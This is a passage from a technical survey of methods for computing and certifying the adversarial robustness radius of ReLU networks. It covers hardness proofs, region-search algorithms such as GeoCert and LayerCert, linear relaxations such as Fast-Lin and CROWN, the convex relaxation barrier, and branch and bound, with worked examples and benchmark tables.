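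When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Fractional inputs would spoil the encoding, because at the centre of the ball every clause neuron outputs 0, even if the formula has no solution. The network therefore adds a penalty for each variable,

ReLU(x_i) − 2 ReLU(x_i − 1/2),

which equals the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let g(x) be the sum of all clause neurons and penalties, minus 1/2. The label is A if g is positive and B otherwise.

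At the centre, the penalties add up to n/2, so the label is A if there are at least three variables. If some assignment satisfies the formula, all clause neurons and penalties are zero at that assignment, so g = −1/2 and the ball contains a point with label B.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, every point in the ball has label A. Rounding each coordinate of any such point to the nearest 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes at least one clause false. Before rounding, each of that clause's three terms equaled the penalty for its variable, so the clause neuron was at least 1 minus these three penalties. Adding the penalties back gives at least 1, so g is at least 1/2. A fast method for deciding whether the ball contains a point with another label would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

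Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is also in NP, so the problem is NP-complete. A yes answer can be certified by the activation pattern of a region that contains an adversarial example. With the pattern fixed, a linear program finds such a point in polynomial time. No comparably short certificate is known for a no answer, so a proof of robustness may have to be very long.

### Approximating the radius

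*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the radius is also hard to approximate, at least in l_1. This matters because a lower bound of half the true radius would often be good enough. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln N of the true radius for every network with N neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as N grows. For N = 10,000, ln N is about 9.2, but the theorem is asymptotic and sets no limit for a particular network.

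The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Each set corresponds to an input that starts at 0, choosing the set raises that input to 1, and the label changes once the chosen sets cover every element. With penalties against fractional values, the l_1 radius is close to the number of sets in the smallest cover.

Weng and colleagues also show that if 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (the exponential time hypothesis), then there is a fixed c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm reaches this ratio in time 2^(o(N^c)).

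### Worst cases and typical networks

These worst-case hardness results show that any fast algorithm must fail on some networks, and the proofs construct such networks specially. Weng and colleagues also introduced fast algorithms that certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values on small trained networks.

The radius of a random network can also be easy to approximate. For wide random networks of fixed depth, one gradient step gives an upper bound on the l_2 radius and the Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound, both of order ‖x‖_2/√n. This is consistent with the theorem of Weng and colleagues, because an algorithm may approximate the radius well for almost all weights and still fail on networks that encode a set-cover problem.

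A single query also tends to be harder for a larger ball, because more neurons are usually unstable over it. The same network can therefore be easy to verify at a small radius and infeasible to verify at a larger one.

The radius is also easier to compute when the number of inputs, n, is small. For fixed n, the number of regions of a network with one hidden layer is at most polynomial in N, so an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with n. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this growth is essentially unavoidable if the exponential time hypothesis holds, even for deciding whether such a network's output is ever positive.

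None of these theorems establishes how hard it is to compute the radius of a trained network. Training can change the difficulty because it affects both the size of the weights and the number of neurons that switch near the data. The practical test for a particular trained network is to run an exact algorithm and see whether it finishes.

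## Exact radii by searching neighbouring regions

In 2019, Jordan and colleagues published GeoCert, an algorithm that computes rho(x) exactly. It starts in the linear region that contains x and searches outwards, one region at a time, until it has found a point on the decision boundary and shown that no other boundary point is closer to x.

### Fitting a ball into a union of polytopes

Within one linear region, the inputs with the same label as x form a convex polytope, because each condition that the predicted class scores higher than a rival restricts the region to a half-space. Over the whole input space, these inputs form a union of polytopes, and rho(x) is the radius of the largest ball centred at x that fits inside the union.

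For a single polytope, the ball's radius is the distance to the closest hyperplane, which is the smaller of d_B and d_D. In a union of polytopes, the ball can cross from one polytope into the next, so its radius is the distance to the closest of the flat convex pieces that make up the union's outer boundary.

The boundary of a general union of polytopes can have far too many pieces to search. Jordan and colleagues construct k polytopes in n dimensions, each defined by two inequalities, whose union has a boundary of at least order k^(n−1) pieces. In three dimensions, for example, ten thin walls passing through a flat plate at different angles can cut each side of the plate into 56 pieces. The union of these 11 polytopes, defined by 22 inequalities in total, then has at least 112 boundary pieces.

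This can't happen in a polyhedral complex, which is a collection of polytopes where any two that meet do so in a complete face, edge or corner of both. The squares of a chessboard form a polyhedral complex, but the bricks in a wall don't, because each brick rests on parts of two others. In a complex, each face is either shared entirely by two polytopes or lies entirely on the outer boundary, so the boundary has at most as many pieces as there are inequalities.

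We can show that the linear regions form a complex by adding the neurons one at a time. The first neuron cuts the space into two half-spaces that share a hyperplane. Each further neuron in the first layer cuts the existing pieces along one hyperplane, so it splits a shared face in the same place for the polytopes on both sides. A neuron in a deeper layer can have different hyperplanes in different regions, but its sum is a continuous function of the input, so the hyperplanes on the two sides of a face still meet it in the same place. Differences between scores are also continuous, so the same argument covers the cuts along the decision boundary.

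The theorem limits the number of boundary pieces relative to the number of regions. It does not limit the number of regions.

### The search and why it is correct

GeoCert doesn't build the whole boundary. It keeps a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the item with the smallest distance.

1. Put every face of the polytope that contains x into the queue, with its distance from x.
2. Take out the nearest face.
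3. If it is a decision face, meaning part of the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise cross it. If the polytope on the other side is new, add its faces to the queue. Return to step 2.

The distance is to the face itself, which may be farther away than its hyperplane, so each one takes a linear or quadratic program.

Suppose GeoCert stops at a decision face at distance d. The label changes there, so rho(x) is at most d. Now suppose some point z closer than d has another label. The segment from x to z starts in the explored polytopes and ends outside them, so it leaves them at some point y. Because the polytopes form a complex, y lies on a face with an explored polytope on only one side. That face must still be in the queue, since removing it would have ended the search or led GeoCert to explore the other side. But the face contains y, which is closer than d, so GeoCert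 would have removed it before the face at distance d. This contradiction shows that rho(x) = d.

By the same argument, rho(x) is at least the distance from x to the face GeoCert has just removed from the queue, so stopping the search early still gives a certified radius. The distance to any decision face that enters the queue is an upper bound on rho(x).

The table shows the search in l_2 for the earlier example, g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x_1) − 3 ReLU(x_2 − 1), from the point (0.5, 0.5).

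| Face taken out | Distance | Region entered | Faces added, with distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | x_1 > 0, x_2 ≤ 1 | x_1 = 0 (0.5); x_2 = 1 (0.5); decision face x_1 = 2 (1.5) |
| x_1 = 0, below x_2 = 1 | 0.5 | x_1 ≤ 0, x_2 ≤ 1 | x_2 = 1, left part (0.707) |
| x_2 = 1, right part | 0.5 | x_1 > 0, x_2 > 1 | x_1 = 0, upper part (0.707); decision face x_1 + 3x_2 = 5 (0.949) |
| x_2 = 1, left part | 0.707 | x_1 ≤ 0, x_2 > 1 | decision face x_2 = 5/3 (1.27) |
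| x_1 = 0, upper part | 0.707 | none, both sides explored | none |
| x_1 + 3x_2 = 5 | 0.949 | stop | |

The two faces at distance 0.707 are closest to x at the corner (0, 1), although the lines containing them are only 0.5 away. During the search, the lower bound rises from 0.5 to 0.707 and then 0.949, while the upper bound falls from 1.5 to 0.949.

### Skipping regions where the margin is large

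In the example, GeoCert explores both regions on the left, although the margin near x is larger there than at x itself. Jordan and colleagues avoid much of this work by changing the order of the queue. The priority of a face becomes the smallest value, over its points y, of

‖y − x‖ + min over rivals j of m_j(y)/L_j,

where m_j is the margin over class j and L_j is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that margin. The second term is a lower bound on how far y is from the decision boundary. It is zero on the boundary, so decision faces keep their true distances. Along a straight line from x the sum never decreases, because each unit of travel adds 1 to the first term and takes at most 1 from the second. The correctness proof needs only these two properties.

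In the example, the Lipschitz constant is √10. The margin is 2 everywhere on the face x_1 = 0, so its priority is 0.5 + 2/√10 ≈ 1.13. The right part of x_2 = 1 has priority 0.949, reached at (2/3, 1). GeoCert crosses that face first, finds the slanted decision face at distance 0.949, and stops after exploring two regions instead of four.

At x the sum equals the simple Lipschitz bound, so the search starts from that bound and improves it. Under the new order, however, the minimum over rival classes makes the problem nonconvex, so GeoCert has to solve one convex program per rival when there are many classes.

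### Experiments on MNIST

On 128 random MNIST images, Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that represents each ReLU with a binary variable, and Fast-Lip, a quick lower bound based on Lipschitz constants. They trained two networks to distinguish 1s from 7s, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. One had 70 hidden neurons in layers of 10, 50 and 10, and the other had 40 in two layers of 20. The table gives averages.

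| Hidden neurons | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact radius | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l_infinity | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | l_infinity | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | l_2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | l_2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The two exact methods, GeoCert and mixed-integer programming, agree on the radius, but GeoCert took 1.2 to 5.9 times as long across the four cases. Fast-Lip took about 0.01 seconds and reached about 71% of the exact radius in l_infinity and 82% in l_2.

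GeoCert took longer on the smaller network because it had to explore more regions. Over 50 images, GeoCert explored an average of 5.1 regions in the 70-neuron network and 25.6 in the 40-neuron one when it ordered them by distance. The Lipschitz ordering reduced these averages to 4.2 and 15.3. With all ten digits instead of two, the Lipschitz ordering reduced the averages more, from 17.1 to 9.7 and from 90.3 to 27.5.

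These are very few regions for networks with 784 inputs. Even when the researchers enlarged the balls around several images until each covered every valid image, they found at most 73 regions in the 70-neuron network, which has 2^70 conceivable activation patterns. The results therefore come from unusually simple networks.

A separate test used a network with three layers of 20 neurons and a limit of five minutes per image, too short for either exact method to finish. On the five images reported, GeoCert's certified radius was between 3% and 28% larger than Fast-Lip's, and it was also larger than the radius from mixed-integer programming on every image. The gap with mixed-integer programming is partly an artefact, because that solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. A result of 2.0 means it had certified a radius of 2 but not yet 4.

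Exact radii can also be used to measure how much an attack overestimates the radius. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. GeoCert's adversarial examples were on average 31.6% closer to the original images in l_2 than the attack's, so the attack overestimated the average radius by about 46%.

### Replacing faces with hyperplanes

GeoCert spends most of its time solving convex programs to find the distances to faces. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the distance to the hyperplane containing each face. In l_2, this takes little more than a dot product, and a graphics processor can compute many of these distances at once.

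The algorithm checks whether x is robust within a fixed radius r. It starts in the region containing x, crosses every hyperplane less than r from x into the neighbouring region, and repeats this in each new region. If it finds no decision hyperplane less than r from x in any of these regions, it reports that x is robust. This answer is always correct because a hyperplane is never farther from x than the face it contains, so the algorithm cannot miss a region that the ball of radius r around x reaches. It may, however, explore unnecessary regions, or even activation patterns that no input produces.

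When a decision hyperplane is closer than r, the algorithm checks the label at the hyperplane's nearest point to x. If it differs from the label of x, that point is an adversarial example. If it is the same, the real piece of the decision boundary may or may not reach into the ball, so the algorithm returns "unknown", which makes the method incomplete.

The two-input network shows a drawback of this approach. The point x = (3, 2) belongs to class B, and the nearest point of class A's boundary is the corner (2, 1), so the l_2 radius at x is √2 ≈ 1.41. The line x_2 = 1 is at distance 1 from x. In the region beyond it, the decision line is x_1 = 2, also at distance 1, but the point on that line nearest to x is (2, 2), which still belongs to class B. For any r above 1 the algorithm returns "unknown", while GeoCert finds the exact radius.

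Such cases were uncommon in the l_2 experiments. Fromherz and colleagues tested 100 images per network at a radius of 0.25, allowing two minutes per image. The first four networks below are for MNIST, and the last two are for Fashion-MNIST, with training that keeps region boundaries away from the data. "Settled" means the answer was either robust or not robust.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Settled by projections | Unknown | Timed out | Settled by GeoCert | Median time, projections | Median time, GeoCert |
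|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 95 | 4 | 1 | 91 | 0.012 s | 11 s |
| 6 × 20 | 88 | 5 | 7 | 58 | 0.17 s | 79 s |
| 9 × 20 | 60 | 3 | 37 | 20 | 7.4 s | over 120 s |
| 3 × 40 | 60 | 3 | 37 | 27 | 6.7 s | over 120 s |
| 4 × 200 | 95 | 4 | 1 | 59 | 0.025 s | 55 s |
| 20 × 100 | 93 | 7 | 0 | 50 | 0.057 s | over 120 s |

These figures come from a version that keeps searching after an inconclusive decision hyperplane, in case there is a real adversarial example elsewhere. Continuing the search reduced unknown answers from 16 to 3 on the nine-layer network. Mixed-integer programming settled 67 images on the smallest network and none on the others.

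A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 was trained even more strongly for easy verification. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier gave a definite answer for all 100 images, in a median of 0.058 seconds. But the network correctly labelled only 27 of the 86 images for which it was proven robust.

The method is less suited to l_infinity, where the nearest point on a hyperplane may not be unique and the algorithm must pick one arbitrarily. At an l_infinity radius of 0.01, it gave no definite answer for any of the five non-robust images on the smallest network. GeoCert and ERAN both identified all five. ERAN, a verifier that first bounds the outputs and then calls an exact solver if necessary, finished on every image of all six networks in that test. The case for projections is therefore strongest in l_2, where they replace quadratic programs.

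### Searching layer by layer

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, still compute exact distances but solve fewer and smaller convex programs. Their algorithm, LayerCert, uses the fact that each layer's hyperplanes subdivide the previous layer's regions.

LayerCert keeps regions in its queue instead of faces. When it removes a region defined by only the first few layers, it adds the subregion containing the region's closest point to x and the neighbouring regions that differ in one neuron of the current layer. When it removes a region defined by all layers, it computes the distance from x to the decision boundary inside that region. It stops when the next region in the queue is at least as far from x as the closest boundary point found so far.

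A program for a first-layer region needs only the first layer's inequalities. With two layers of 20 neurons, it has 20 inequalities instead of 40. Lim and colleagues proved that, except in certain ties, each program LayerCert solves can be matched to its own program among those GeoCert solves, and that the LayerCert program's constraints are a subset of the GeoCert program's.

The hierarchy also lets LayerCert discard many regions together. If a quick bound shows that the decision boundary cannot cross a large region within the ball, LayerCert skips all of that region's subregions. Another bound can give a half-space that contains all of the decision boundary inside the ball, and the search can then start at the closest point of that half-space.

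Lim and colleagues tested 12 networks with two to five hidden layers on 100 images of 1s and 7s, using the l_infinity norm and a single processor core. With both kinds of bound, LayerCert was 2.6 to 10 times as fast as GeoCert with distance ordering and 1.9 to 6.5 times as fast as GeoCert with Lipschitz ordering. For three layers of 20 neurons, LayerCert took 23 seconds on average, compared with 212 for GeoCert with distance ordering and 90 with Lipschitz ordering. For four layers of 50, LayerCert took 54 seconds, compared with 336 and 269. Some searches on the larger networks still reached the 30-minute limit.

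### Why the search stalls as networks grow

Any search ordered by distance must explore every region closer to x than the decision boundary is, and ordinary networks can have an enormous number of these regions. In the one-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons discussed earlier, the average radius is at least 200 times the estimated distance to the nearest region boundary. If the hyperplanes are evenly spaced, about 200 of them cross the ball of that radius around x, and with 784 inputs they could create as many as 2^200 ≈ 10^60 regions.

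The shape of a typical region is less of an obstacle. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all weights the average number of faces per region is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the width and depth. They also proved an upper bound, independent of the number of inputs, on how many faces one must cross to get from any region to any other. In networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the most crossings needed was about 76 with four inputs and 71 with five, even though the average number of regions rose from about 624,000 to 5 million. An adversarial example can therefore be reached from x by crossing relatively few faces, but proving that none exists within a given distance requires checking in every direction.

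The number of neurons poorly predicts the number of regions. Gaines and Bi tried to list all the regions of a house-price network with 8 inputs and 128 neurons, but gave up after 8 million. A network for landing a simulated spacecraft, with the same number of inputs and neurons, has only 734 regions within its operating domain. Counting only the regions in that domain may explain part of the difference, but training matters too. Fromherz and colleagues found the specially trained network with 2,000 neurons much easier to verify than the nine-layer MNIST network with 180.

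### Faster enumeration since 2025

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026), the source of the spacecraft figure, presents a much faster way of listing regions. Like LayerCert, the method works layer by layer. Once it has found a first-layer region, the subregions inside do not depend on any other first-layer region, so separate processors can explore them without a shared queue. The method is meant for proving that a controlled system settles into its resting state, which requires checking every region of a network.

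| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Regions in the domain | Hyperlyve | Fastest earlier tool tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350 s |
| Rejoin (reinforcement learning) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s | over 3,600 s |

For a network like ACAS Xu, this makes exact radii practical for any number of inputs x within the domain. The list of regions doesn't depend on x, so once it exists, each radius takes at most one small convex program per region and rival class. Hyperlyve could also help with a query at a fixed l_infinity radius, because an l_infinity ball is a polytope and can serve as the domain. The processors could then explore the regions in any order.

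The networks in Yarbrough and colleagues' enumeration benchmark have at most eight inputs, far fewer than image networks, and the worst-case time is still exponential. Their method of constructing a region takes at most on the order of h^(n/2) operations for h hyperplanes and n inputs. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the exponent would be 392. They expect the older approach of solving linear programs to become the better choice as n grows.

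*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses face-crossing to list the regions needed to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) puts the practical limit of full enumeration at thousands of neurons, an order of magnitude fewer than most modern networks have. *Fit-LRP* (2026), which verifies control systems over polytopes, still describes the computation needed to enumerate regions as an obstacle to choosing those polytopes well.

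## Provable lower bounds from relaxing the ReLU, and splitting to make them exact

Most verifiers treat the whole ball at once instead of searching it region by region. They replace each ReLU with simpler constraints that allow every input-output pair the ReLU can produce on the ball, then compute a lower bound on the margin under those constraints. If this bound is positive for every rival class, the label is constant on the ball.

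### From a margin bound to a certified radius

Suppose a verifier computes, for each rival, a lower bound B(r) on the margin throughout the ball of radius r around x. If B(r) is positive for every rival, r is a certified radius. Otherwise, the ball may contain an adversarial example, or the bound may be too loose.

B(r) usually has no simple formula, because the bounds on the hidden neurons also change with r. Verifiers therefore test different values of r to look for the largest that passes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The procedure increases r exponentially until a query fails, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed. It returns the largest radius that passed. Each midpoint test halves the interval, so ten tests shrink an interval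 of length 1 to less than 0.001.

With a complete verifier, every failed query yields an adversarial example, so this bisection bounds the true radius rho(x) from above and below. An incomplete verifier guarantees only the lower bound.

Queries become harder as the radius being tested approaches the true radius, because the smallest margin in the ball is then close to zero and a slightly loose bound is enough to spoil the proof. In the experiments in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), many queries timed out even with an hour each, particularly near the radius where the answer changes from robust to not robust.

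### Layer norms and intervals

The oldest bound of this kind is the margin divided by the product of the layers' norms. This product is a Lipschitz constant, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. Computing the bound requires no bisection because the constant holds for the whole input space.

A network with one input shows what this bound loses. Let

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|, and let the label depend on the sign of g. At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the robustness radius is 1. Both neurons switch at 0, so d_B, the distance to the edge of the linear region, is zero and the single-region certificate proves nothing.

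The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the output layer has weights −1 and −1. Each layer has an l_2 norm of √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. The product is twice the true Lipschitz constant of 1 because a change in x moves the two hidden sums in opposite directions, while the output layer responds most strongly when both hidden outputs move in the same direction.

Interval propagation instead computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If a neuron receives w·y + b and each y_i lies between known limits, we get the smallest possible sum by using the lower limit of y_i where w_i is positive and the upper limit where w_i is negative. Swapping the limits gives the largest possible sum. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output.

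For x between −r and r, both hidden outputs in the example lie between 0 and r. The interval bound is therefore g(x) ≥ 1 − 2r, which again certifies a radius of 0.5. The calculation doesn't account for the two neurons sharing an input, so it allows both outputs to equal r at once, although one of them is always zero.

For l_infinity balls, interval propagation gives bounds at least as tight as those from the product of the layers' l_infinity norms. If no output of one layer can change by more than s, no weighted sum in the next layer can change by more than s times that next layer's norm, and the ReLU never increases a change. Interval propagation can be tighter because it bounds each neuron separately and accounts for neurons that stay off. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes it as the incomplete verifier that requires the least computation.

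### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

A linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Let t be the sum a neuron receives, and suppose t lies in [l, u] throughout the ball. There are three cases.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output is exactly t.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and its output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and its output y satisfies

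max(0, t) ≤ y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The upper limit is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at l and u. The pairs (t, y) that satisfy the inequalities form the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph on [l, u].

The relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons, because the ReLU is already linear in the other two cases. The triangle's height above the ReLU is greatest at t = 0, where it is u|l|/(u − l). This height is 0.5 for a neuron with the range [−1, 1] but only 0.09 for one with the range [−0.1, 1], so a neuron whose range barely crosses zero adds little error.

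Weng and colleagues turned this into a fast algorithm, Fast-Lin, by replacing the triangle with two parallel lines:

ut/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The algorithm writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the sums entering that layer, which are themselves linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the step back to the input gives a bound of the form

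m(x') ≥ A·x' + c for every x' in the ball.

By Hölder's inequality, the smallest value of the right-hand side on the ball is A·x + c − r‖A‖_q. The algorithm finds l and u for the hidden neurons by applying the same procedure to each neuron as if it were an output, starting with the first layer. Every layer needs its own pass back to the input, so the computing time grows with the square of the depth.

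In the one-input example, both neurons have the range [−r, r], so their upper lines are (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. The x terms cancel when these are added, leaving r, so g(x) ≥ 1 − r. The certified radius is 1, the true value. Unlike interval propagation, the linear bound preserves the fact that one sum rises when the other falls.

If the ball fits inside a single linear region, no neuron is unstable and the linear bound is exact. A query therefore succeeds at the smaller of d_B and d_D, or at least at any slightly smaller radius. Bisection can then test balls that cross many regions, which the single-region certificate does not cover.

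The table gives l_infinity radii from Weng and colleagues for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Each figure is an average over 100 images and concerns the distance to one randomly chosen rival class. The linear program uses the triangles directly instead of the parallel lines.

| Hidden layers | Product of norms | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Closest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
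| 1 | 0.00263 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.0082 | infeasible | 0.130 |

With two hidden layers, Fast-Lin certifies a radius about 300 times that of the norm product. It reached 91% of the linear program's radius and took 1.1 seconds per image instead of 53. But the gap between the certified radius and the radius found by the attack grows with depth, from a factor of about 4 to 16. Loose ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so a neuron can be treated as unstable even if it never switches inside the ball.

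Weng and colleagues' other algorithm, Fast-Lip, uses the ranges to tighten the Lipschitz constant. For each input coordinate, it finds the on/off choice of the unstable neurons that maximizes the derivative. In the one-input example, the two neurons contribute −1 and +1 to the derivative, so its absolute value is at most 1 and Fast-Lip also certifies the exact radius. On the network with one hidden layer, Fast-Lip certified 5.10 in the l_1 norm, compared with 4.47 for the linear program. On deeper networks it certified smaller radii than Fast-Lin in every norm.

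The lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one. For any slope a between 0 and 1, the line y = at lies on or below the ReLU everywhere. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses this freedom in an algorithm called CROWN, which sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On the two large networks compared across all three norms, CROWN's certified radii were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and took roughly twice as long to compute. The method also works for smooth units such as the sigmoid, which have no linear regions.

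Liu and colleagues noticed that a failed query can still certify a smaller radius. Suppose a query with r = 1 around x = 0 gives the bound 0.1 − 0.5x'. The query fails because the bound falls to −0.4 at x' = 1. But the bound is valid throughout the ball and stays positive up to x' = 0.2, so it certifies a radius of 0.2. In general, the certified radius is the smaller of r and (A·x + c)/‖A‖_q, minimised over the rivals. This radius raises the lower end of the bisection interval, so the search needs fewer steps.

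### The convex barrier

Choosing the lines more carefully improves the bound only up to a limit. On a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, Weng and colleagues found an average l_infinity radius of 0.0309 with Fast-Lin and 0.0319 with the full linear program, while the exact value was 0.0777. With one hidden layer, the ranges [l, u] are exact, so the gap between the linear program and the exact value comes entirely from the triangles.

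*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to any verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately, given only the range of its input. No such verifier can give a tighter bound than the linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron. Fast-Lin and CROWN are faster, approximate ways of solving that program.

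Some verifiers work on the dual problem instead. They replace the requirement that each neuron's output equal the ReLU of its input with a penalty for violations, scaled by a multiplier. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that the best multipliers for the original problem give exactly the same bound as the triangle relaxation, even though the original problem contains the exact ReLUs.

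They then measured the limit by solving the linear programs exactly, including one for each end of each hidden neuron's range. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows the share of MNIST test images that a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons either misclassifies or does not classify robustly. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and the certificates give upper bounds. The exact solver often reached its one-hour limit per query, so it gives a range.

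| Training | l_infinity radius | Attack | Exact solver | Triangles, solved exactly | Triangles, fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Through the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved that at most 34.4% of the test images fail, while the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 61.6%. So at least 27% of the images are correctly classified and robust, but no verifier in this family can prove that they are. For the last network, which its developers trained to make the relaxation tight, the two bounds differ by less than three percentage points.

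The certified radii are also loose. On ten MNIST images per network, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. These ratios may overstate the looseness somewhat, because the attack can miss closer adversarial examples. The comparison with the exact solver does not have this problem.

A verifier can get past the barrier by using more information than the range of each neuron's input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but uses the separate inputs to its weighted sum. Consider ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The sum lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle allows an output of up to (x_1 + x_2)/2. The tightest concave upper bound over these inputs is the smaller of x_1 and x_2. At (1, 0), the triangle allows 0.5, while the tighter bound gives the correct output,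 0. The resulting fast algorithm did better on a standard set of test networks than the best possible algorithm limited to triangles.

### Splitting a neuron into two cases

Another way past the barrier is to consider the on and off states of an unstable neuron separately. In each case the neuron is linear, so its triangle disappears. Take the network

g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

and the ball of radius 1 around 0, which is the interval [−1, 1]. The true minimum of g is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the label is constant on the interval.

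Both neurons are unstable. The first has the range [−1, 1] and a negative weight, so the relaxation replaces it with its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The second has the range [−1.5, 0.5] and a positive weight, so the relaxation uses its lower limit, max(0, x − 0.5). Together these give

g(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2 max(0, x − 0.5),

whose minimum is −0.15, again at x = 0.5. The proof fails. The whole error of 0.25 comes from the first neuron, because the triangle's lower limit is the ReLU itself.

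Splitting the first neuron gives two cases. If it is off, x is at most 0, so the second neuron is also off and g = 0.6. If it is on, its output is exactly x, and the bound becomes 0.6 − x + 2 max(0, x − 0.5), whose minimum is 0.1. g is positive in both cases, so one split proves the claim and finds the exact minimum.

The table also shows the largest radius around 0 that each method certifies for this network. No adversarial example exists at any distance, because g never falls below 0.1.

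| Method | Lower bound on [−1, 1] | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| CROWN | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fast-Lin | −0.15 | 0.625 |
| Triangles | −0.15 | 0.7 |
| Triangles, first neuron split | 0.1 | unlimited |

CROWN does worse than Fast-Lin here. Its rule sets the second neuron's slope to 0, which minimises the area for that neuron but leaves nothing to offset the downward slope of the first neuron's line. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so a fixed rule for each neuron can miss it.

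### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats such splits until every case has an answer. The verifier starts with the whole ball and computes a lower bound. If the bound is positive, the case is closed. If the verifier finds an adversarial example, it reports the example and stops. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the case into one with the neuron on and one with it off, and computes a new bound for each.

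The procedure is complete because once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron, the network is linear on what remains of the ball, and a convex program (a linear one for l_infinity) finds the exact minimum. Each way of fixing all the unstable neurons corresponds to at most one linear region, so branch and bound, like GeoCert, searches over regions. But a single bound can rule out all the regions that share a few on/off states. The worst case is still exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

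The choice of which neuron to split matters. If the verifier in the example splits the second neuron instead of the first and keeps the first neuron's range at [−1, 1], the bound stays at −0.15 in both cases, x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. If it also updates the range, the split succeeds. When x ≤ 0.5, the first neuron's range shrinks to [−1, 0.5] and its upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, which gives a minimum of 0.1. When x ≥ 0.5, both neurons are on and g = x − 0.4, which is at least 0.1.

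Most rules for choosing the neuron are heuristics. *E-Globe* (2026) cites two common ones, which estimate how much each split would improve the bound.

A verifier can also split a box of inputs into smaller boxes, on which the linear bounds are tighter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this for control systems. Input splitting suits systems with few inputs, because halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would create 2^784 boxes.

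### The mixed-integer encoding

A general optimisation solver can do the splitting if the verifier describes the network in a suitable form. The encoding that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used in 2019 gives each unstable neuron a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ uz and y ≤ t − l(1 − z).

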